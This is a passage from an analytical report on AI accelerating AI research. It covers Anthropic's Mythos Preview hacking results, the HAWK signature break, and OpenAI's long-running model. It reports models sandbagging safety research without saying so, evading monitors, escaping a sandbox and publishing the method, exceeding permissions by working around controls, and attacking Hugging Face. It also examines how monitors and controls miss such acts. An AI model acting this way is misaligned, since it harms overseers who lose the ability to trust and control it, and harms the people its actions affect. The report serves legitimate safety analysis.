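2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

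According to a footnote, double the rate means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), rather than the 18-fold gain that "doubling" might suggest.

Between August and early November, Anthropic began to describe itself publicly as closer to the threshold. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that private version.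 In early November, in the filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the policy and METR's published findings that Anthropic has already crossed the line. She took no part in her METR colleagues' study and did not see the unredacted report. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold.

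The second condition is easy to satisfy, since it requires only a plausible cause, and METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the change. The first is a close call. METR's best estimate is almost exactly two, but its range extends well below and above that, and its comparison period may not match the policy's baseline. The policy doesn't specify how sure Anthropic must be. Anthropic could defend "not yet" if the policy requires a clear demonstration. If the threshold is meant to give early warning, a central estimate of about two should be enough, because progress would continue for months while Anthropic waited for a narrower range.

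### How much faster must researchers be?

Cotra argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of three in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms must contribute 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

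Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, with the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of each. With no extra compute, labour must then be four times as productive to double the rate of discovery, and nine times as productive to triple it. Because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, she thinks the productivity multiplier today may be around ten. Each researcher would then get ten days' work done in a day, which is worth more than having nine new colleagues because larger teams lose time to coordination.

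The result is sensitive to the exponent assumed for labour. If it is 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery takes a speed-up of about five instead of nine. If it is 0.3, tripling the rate takes a speed-up of nearly 40.

If AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress would be 1.4 times as fast under Cotra's square-root rule. The half of progress that comes from compute in the example would be unaffected, so the overall pace would rise by only about 20%. That is within the range Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for 2026, which Mowshowitz reports as an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's attribution to AI therefore needs evidence that Anthropic's researchers have become several times as productive.

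### Code, trials and surveys

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In the third quarter the figure was more than 45 times, and in September Claude wrote more than 90% of the code, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

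Code output is a poor measure of research speed. By that measure, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times as fast from one quarter to the next, and none of METR's published estimates are close to that. Anthropic said that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what the eightfold figure might imply. If programming takes 60% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job takes 47.5% as long as before, a 2.1-fold speed-up. Even instant programming would give no more than a 2.5-fold speed-up, because the other 40% of the work would remain. Kwa's own economic models all give a speed-up of more than twofold from coding agents, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That is a big assumption, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose. Others at METR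 disagree with his conclusion.

Anthropic also tries to measure research directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might soon change. The estimate and METR's understanding are compatible if Claude mostly leads the less critical work.

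Since May 2025, Anthropic has tested each new model on making a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and had models suggest a better next step. A judging model, given the outcome of the work, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly, so the results show improvement between models, not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

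Randomised trials give the most reliable evidence on people's speed, but they have produced smaller effects. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The 16 developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Better tools have changed the result, and a METR pilot trial has since found a 1.8-fold speed-up.

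Trials of this kind now probably understate the benefit of AI. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reproduces METR's explanation that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

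People's own estimates are higher and less trustworthy. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by between 1.4 and 2 times. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered a real fourfold speed-up of all their work very unlikely.

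METR had already criticised using such surveys as evidence of safety. In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence.

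Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, near her estimate of ten. Self-reports have been unreliable, so this only weakly supports her estimate. No published trial has found a speed-up close to the fourfold minimum in her calculation. Anthropic's researchers have stronger models and far more compute than the people in METR's trials, so the trial results don't contradict her estimate, but only the redacted evidence could confirm it.

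On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, nevertheless moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Every author now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

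These forecasts assume that faster progress will speed up further progress. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Planners should prepare for a possible 2027 arrival, but they should not treat the forecasts and METR's estimate as independent evidence.

### Whether safety research speeds up too

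Faster research would worry safety planners less if it helped safety work equally, and some results suggest that it can. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

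That problem came with a numerical score, as do the tasks on which agents improve fastest. Much of safety research has no such score, including the design of new evaluations, which METR had found models were weak at.

A model may also do worse on safety work for reasons unrelated to skill. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that its staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched programming tasks, presented as either safety or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

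At those rates, a safety team would need about 1.6 times as many runs as a capabilities team to complete the same number of items. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some safety research looks harmful out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors. OpenAI said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, but Astra instead handed in worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A team that doesn't know its assistant is holding back may conclude that a promising method has failed. The gap grew during RL, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

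The finding concerns one OpenAI model, and nobody has shown that Claude does the same at Anthropic. METR's 1.9 is an estimate of capability progress, and no comparable figure exists for safety research.

Outside review cannot speed up much while it depends on interviews, negotiated access and redactions. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier, might have crossed the early warning threshold. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

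## Claude Mythos Preview: a sudden gain in hacking ability

As far as outsiders could see, Anthropic's progress sped up with a single model. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a full system card, but kept the model off general sale because it was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic states in the card that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to its safety plan.

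### From finding flaws to exploiting them

To attack software, an intruder usually has to find a vulnerability, a flaw that could let them in, and then write an exploit, a program that uses that flaw. In March 2026 Anthropic still considered its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

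| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox 147 | 2 | 181 |
| Reproducing known flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 67%, later revised to 74% | 83% |
| Open-source targets fully taken over, with one run from each of about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 16 steps | 22 steps |

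The 181 exploits include repeated attacks on the same Firefox flaws. When Anthropic turned the experiment into a standard test, nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. The test also left out the sandbox, a layer of protection around the real browser. Mythos Preview still beat earlier models after Anthropic removed those two flaws. It could exploit four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

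Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the simulated network to test whether a model can link many steps into a complete attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. However, the model's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on inference compute.

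Mythos Preview at first failed a second AISI simulation, of an industrial control system. A stronger version, which Anthropic's partners received, completed it on 3 of 10 attempts, as Epoch AI notes in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anyone who had based an inability argument on the first result would soon have had to withdraw it.

In several weeks of searching, Mythos Preview also found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This may matter more for a threat model than the benchmark scores, because it widens the group of people who could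 attempt an attack.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that it was. Epoch AI found evidence on both sides. Twenty-one major organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, heavily checked networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased.

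Epoch AI is much more confident about exploits. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good, which was nearly true of an early version of Mythos Preview.

### Who could use it

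*Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme for giving the model to defenders. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

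Anthropic monitored the partners' use but did not block dangerous requests, though it planned to block them in models for the public. Blocking requests to write exploits would have stopped much of the partners' work, because defenders write exploits to check that a flaw is real. So this safeguard depended mainly on choosing trustworthy users.

Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but they worry that attackers might benefit more during the transition. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine its exploits into complete attacks concerned them most.

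The restrictions on outsiders did not address the risk from Anthropic's own use of the model. Staff had been using early versions since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a closed-off computer. It escaped, then posted details of its method on obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company judged the risk of the model acting against its developers' wishes to be very low, but higher than for any earlier model.

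### Eight points in two months

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Their announcements came 61 days apart. At the earlier rate of just under 16 points a year, an eight-point gain would have taken about six months, so by this simple calculation progress was about three times as fast.

Anthropic compared the slopes of the trend line before and after a break, and estimated that growth sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on where it put the break. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6.

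The higher estimate depends on a line through only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so an error in either score isn't averaged out. If Mythos Preview's true score were two points lower, which is within its margin of error, the estimated speed-up would drop by about 0.8 with the break at Opus 4.6. With the break at Opus 4.5, it would drop by only about 0.3, because the line includes a third model and covers a period more than twice as long.

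The simple estimate also depends on release dates. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the eight points would have taken 91 days and the estimate would have been a doubling. Anthropic may not have used the announcement dates, because growth of 67.4 points a year would have added about 11 points in 61 days rather than eight. The score itself is also imprecise, since few benchmarks were hard enough to test a model at this level.

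The jump was real, since Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend line on any of these calculations. But two or three models are too few to tell whether the line had become steeper or had only moved up.

### Three explanations and the models that followed

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was a much bigger model. Todd points out that it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. An unusually big increase in size brings future gains early, but a developer can't keep making such increases every two months.

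Another possibility is that the index overstated the model's general ability. Most of its benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, which may have tuned its models toward them. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the normal trend of Epoch's public index, but Todd explains that these were rescaled from Anthropic's scores, so they are not an independent check. AISI's network test is better evidence because Anthropic did not write it. Mythos Preview did well there too, so tuning can't explain the whole gain in hacking, though it may have inflated the general score.

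The most worrying explanation was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. If so, later models should have pulled further away from the old trend. Anthropic rejected this explanation in April. It had interviewed the people behind the advances, who said the models of the time had not helped them much. Anthropic could not publish the details, so outsiders had to take the most direct evidence on trust.

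Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it trailed the earlier model, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 was about one point above the old trend line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as support for the view that model size explains the jump. Opus 4.8 followed in May and did not beat Mythos Preview either, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 (2026).

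Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, is more informative because it belongs to the same class as Mythos Preview. Anthropic scored it at 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview after refitting the index. The gain of 2.4 points in 63 days works out to about 14 a year, close to the old rate. Mythos 5.1 gained another 2.5 points over the next 84 days, or about 11 a year. These rates are rough because each gain is smaller than its margin of error, but neither model's score rose further above the old trend line. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the jump was a one-time event.

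The public scores best fit a one-time jump, most likely caused by a larger model. But the unreleased models in METR's later study stayed on a steeper trend. Model size might explain the jump in April, while something else sustained the pace afterwards. Someone planning in September from published scores alone would have expected progress to return to its old rate.

### Why the gain was hard to foresee

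Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A safety team therefore can't rely on watching for a dedicated hacking project, because any effort to improve a programming assistant may also improve its ability to hack. Moonshot had the same problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its hacking ability after the company removed security material from its training.

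Steady improvement can also look sudden in this field. Suppose an exploit requires eight steps to succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the exploit on 0.4% of attempts. If its success rate on each step rises to 90%, it will complete 43%. Anyone tracking only finished exploits would see a sudden jump, even if the success rate on each step had risen steadily. Tests that credit partial progress, as AISI's does by counting steps, should give earlier warning.

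Even with warning, developers could not simply train the skill away, because a model that fixes flaws needs the same understanding of the code as an attacker. Anthropic's monitors sort requests into three groups: those that are almost never legitimate, such as building a self-spreading worm; writing exploits, which has some legitimate uses; and finding flaws, which has many. In the last two groups, the text of a request may not reveal who is asking or why.

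### The withdrawal of HAWK

Software companies can repair a faulty program, but sometimes the weakness is in the mathematics a system is built on. HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update came from its supposed sender. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

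On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a usage cost of about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

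PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They could respond so quickly because nobody had deployed it. If banks or phone makers had built it into their products, they would have had to choose a replacement, test it and install it on every device. That might take longer than the 90 days the software industry conventionally allows between finding a flaw and publishing it. The search had taken less than three days of model time, at a cost many criminal groups could afford.

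The case also supports giving a powerful model to careful users first, because HAWK might otherwise have become a standard before anyone noticed the weakness.

### What the head start achieved

The restricted release gave defenders time, and they used most of it to find flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to an update to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148.

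Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which had rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or about one in seven. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

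Schneier finds the small number of patches suspicious and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. The small number is fairly easy to explain, since most reports were still within the 90-day window and some fixes go out without an announcement. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Anthropic has published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which will let outsiders confirm later that it had them in April. Until then, Schneier's objection to being asked for trust is fair.

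Companies that repaired their own code worked faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7, a weaker but publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. This suggests that many defenders needed staff and a quick way to install fixes more than they needed Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many rivals would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend implies a similar timescale, with ordinary progress reaching its level in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 allowing for uncertainty. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which let anyone download a model with substantial skill at writing exploits. Its hacking scores come from Moonshot's own test,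 so they don't prove that it had caught up with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's own plans changed even faster. In the 2 June post, it said it had "yet to develop" the safeguards it would need for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but passes hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests suggested that this protection was extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Within days the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, then let them return in July. By September, Fable 5.1 let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, but its filters still blocked riskier work.

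The partners were also unevenly spread across industries. Anthropic acknowledged that its first group had few members from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them from those industries. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. Even if only 100,000 needed it, the roughly 200 partners would make up about 0.2% of them.

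Everyone else benefits only when a supplier fixes shared software and they install the update. Many hospitals and small companies are slow to install updates, and Mythos Preview could also write exploits for known flaws that users had not yet patched. Anthropic decided who got early access, though it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work of this kind. In October it moved the partners into a wider programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply to Anthropic to join.

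## OpenAI's long-running model: internal use paused after tests missed problems

When a company keeps a model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, its own staff can still use it. In 2026 OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model took actions it had no permission to take, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior. The company paused access, rebuilt its safeguards and then restored access. It described the case on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

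### A model that kept trying

The model was already known for disproving a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a result OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a rescaled grid does slightly better. Erdős conjectured that the number could never grow faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n increases. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof, and the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

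OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. Its persistence is useful on hard problems, where most ideas fail, but it caused trouble when the obstacle was a security restriction. OpenAI's earlier models would stop at such a restriction and return to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes exceeded its permissions. In one case it told the user, and wrote in its chain of thought, that it was working around a control.

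Many safety controls for AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. OpenAI found that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to a result nobody would have approved. Similarly, an office assistant who may spend up to £100 without asking could make twelve purchases of £90, each within the limit, and spend £1,080 in total.

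### Why tests of short tasks missed the problem

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unwanted action at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such action in n steps is 1 − 0.999^n. This is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

Most test tasks are much shorter than that. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 2,518 agent runs on standard benchmarks. The runs average 28 steps on SWE-bench and 33 on TerminalBench. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action, a 33-step run has only a 3% chance of containing one. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting how many runs contain a violation as well as how many steps do, because a system can look safe on average and still produce rare, catastrophic sequences of actions.

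Developers need long tests, however, because the risk at each step depends on what has already happened. If steps were independent, short tests would be enough. Thirty runs of 33 steps contain about as many steps as one run of 1,000, so they would be about as likely to reveal the problem, and testers could calculate the risk of a longer run.

One reason is that a long run can produce more text than the model can take in at once. The scaffolding then replaces older text with a summary, which may keep the goal but lose the limits on what the model may do. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models on simulated office and computing tasks that the models could always finish by permitted means. No model crossed the limits when the summary kept them, but models did so in 87% of runs when it left them out. The researchers removed the limits deliberately,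 so the result does not show how often ordinary summaries lose them.

Instructions can also lose their effect while they are still in a model's input. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a set of formatting rules near the start of a debugging session. With many tool descriptions added to its input, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it always included an incident number that another rule required. A monitor that checked only for the number would have found nothing wrong. Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rules. Gamage did not test whether bans on dangerous actions fade in the same way, but OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

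A model's earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers from a list, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did later. Reasoning models did not show this effect, so it may matter less for a model like OpenAI's.

Even the first steps of a long task may go differently from the same steps in a short one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two open reasoning models. In each, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain a large part of the drop. These were errors in a simple task, not unauthorised actions, but they are a reason not to treat a short test as a sample of a long run.

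Dependence between steps can also make the simple formula overestimate the risk. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.2% risk per step and the other half carry none. The average risk per step is still 0.1%, but 43% of 1,000-step runs will contain an unwanted action, instead of the 63% the formula gives, because all the risk falls on half the tasks.

Mixtures like this make it hard to tell from success rates whether an agent becomes less reliable as it works. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. This predicts an 80% time horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues had found about a fifth. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that, for the type of curve METR fits, any ratio of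 the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon below a quarter is also compatible with a failure rate that stays constant or rises within each task. To find out which is true, testers have to compare results at the same point in shorter and longer runs.

### The response, and a small replay

After pausing access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It also trained the model to keep following its instructions over long runs, and worked to make it less likely to act without permission while pursuing a user's goal.

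OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops, looking for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who now has better tools for inspecting what the model has done and decides whether to let the work continue. But the user wants the task finished and may be too ready to dismiss an alarm.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. One of the missed actions timed out before taking effect. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

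OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, the share of unwanted actions caught, the rate of false alarms or the dates of the pause. The result is hard to interpret without the number of cases. If the safeguards had caught the serious action in 20 out of 20 independent cases, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The replay also covered only failures OpenAI already knew about, some of which had probably shaped the safeguards, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI acknowledges that the model would not necessarily attempt the same action again, because its behaviour varies and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. Replaying failed runs also cannot show how often the monitor interrupts acceptable ones. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

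### Internal use is already a risk

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers should combine testing with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause that use. The case supports this conclusion, because staff found failures that the tests had missed, and the company could withdraw the model from a small group far more easily than from the public.

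The objection is that OpenAI discovered the danger by exposing itself to it, and a pause helps only if staff notice the problem while they can still limit the damage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that internal models are often more capable than public ones and may have access to training systems, model weights and security controls. A model with that access could interfere with safety research or the training of its successor. At least one of the long-running model's unwanted actions had effects outside OpenAI that the company could not fully undo, though they appear to have been harmless.

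Outsiders have little chance to notice problems with a model that a company uses only internally. After a public launch, users and researchers find faults and press the company to fix them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal use produces no such feedback. According to Delaney and colleagues, two new laws, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the leading time horizon would grow by almost 80% between quarterly reports.

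METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a rare outside view of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR considered whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR wants outsiders to do such reviews regularly, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This review was a voluntary pilot, and any company could have withdrawn without the public being told.

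In July 2026 several models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI accepted much of the objection in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Its earlier monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest RL runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned RL run on hold.

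The company also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the work. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds could take 360 more steps in that hour, so OpenAI still needs barriers that work without a person.

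By September, OpenAI required models of the GPT-6 Astra class to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and it monitored their full runs, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra. This partly answers the objection, because testing can now catch some failures before staff encounter them. OpenAI also published a comparison of a kind missing from its July account. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to, so the lower rate is not conclusive evidence that it misbehaved less often.

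Some developers may keep their strongest models internal for much longer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Mills reports for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen unnamed sources described models that were far stronger than the public ones and very hard to contain in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders can't easily check the sources' claims, but Anthropic is right about internal use.

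In August, Anthropic was already using a model of this kind, "Model 2", heavily for programming, agent work and generating data, and had no plans to release it, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### When a model keeps learning after its tests

All these safeguards are easier to test if the model stays the same. Developers normally fix a model's weights before evaluating and releasing it, and test it again when they update it. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model's weights kept changing as people used it. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations works differently, by adding text to the model's input. Developers can delete stored text, but they have no reliable way to remove something harmful the model has learned from its weights.

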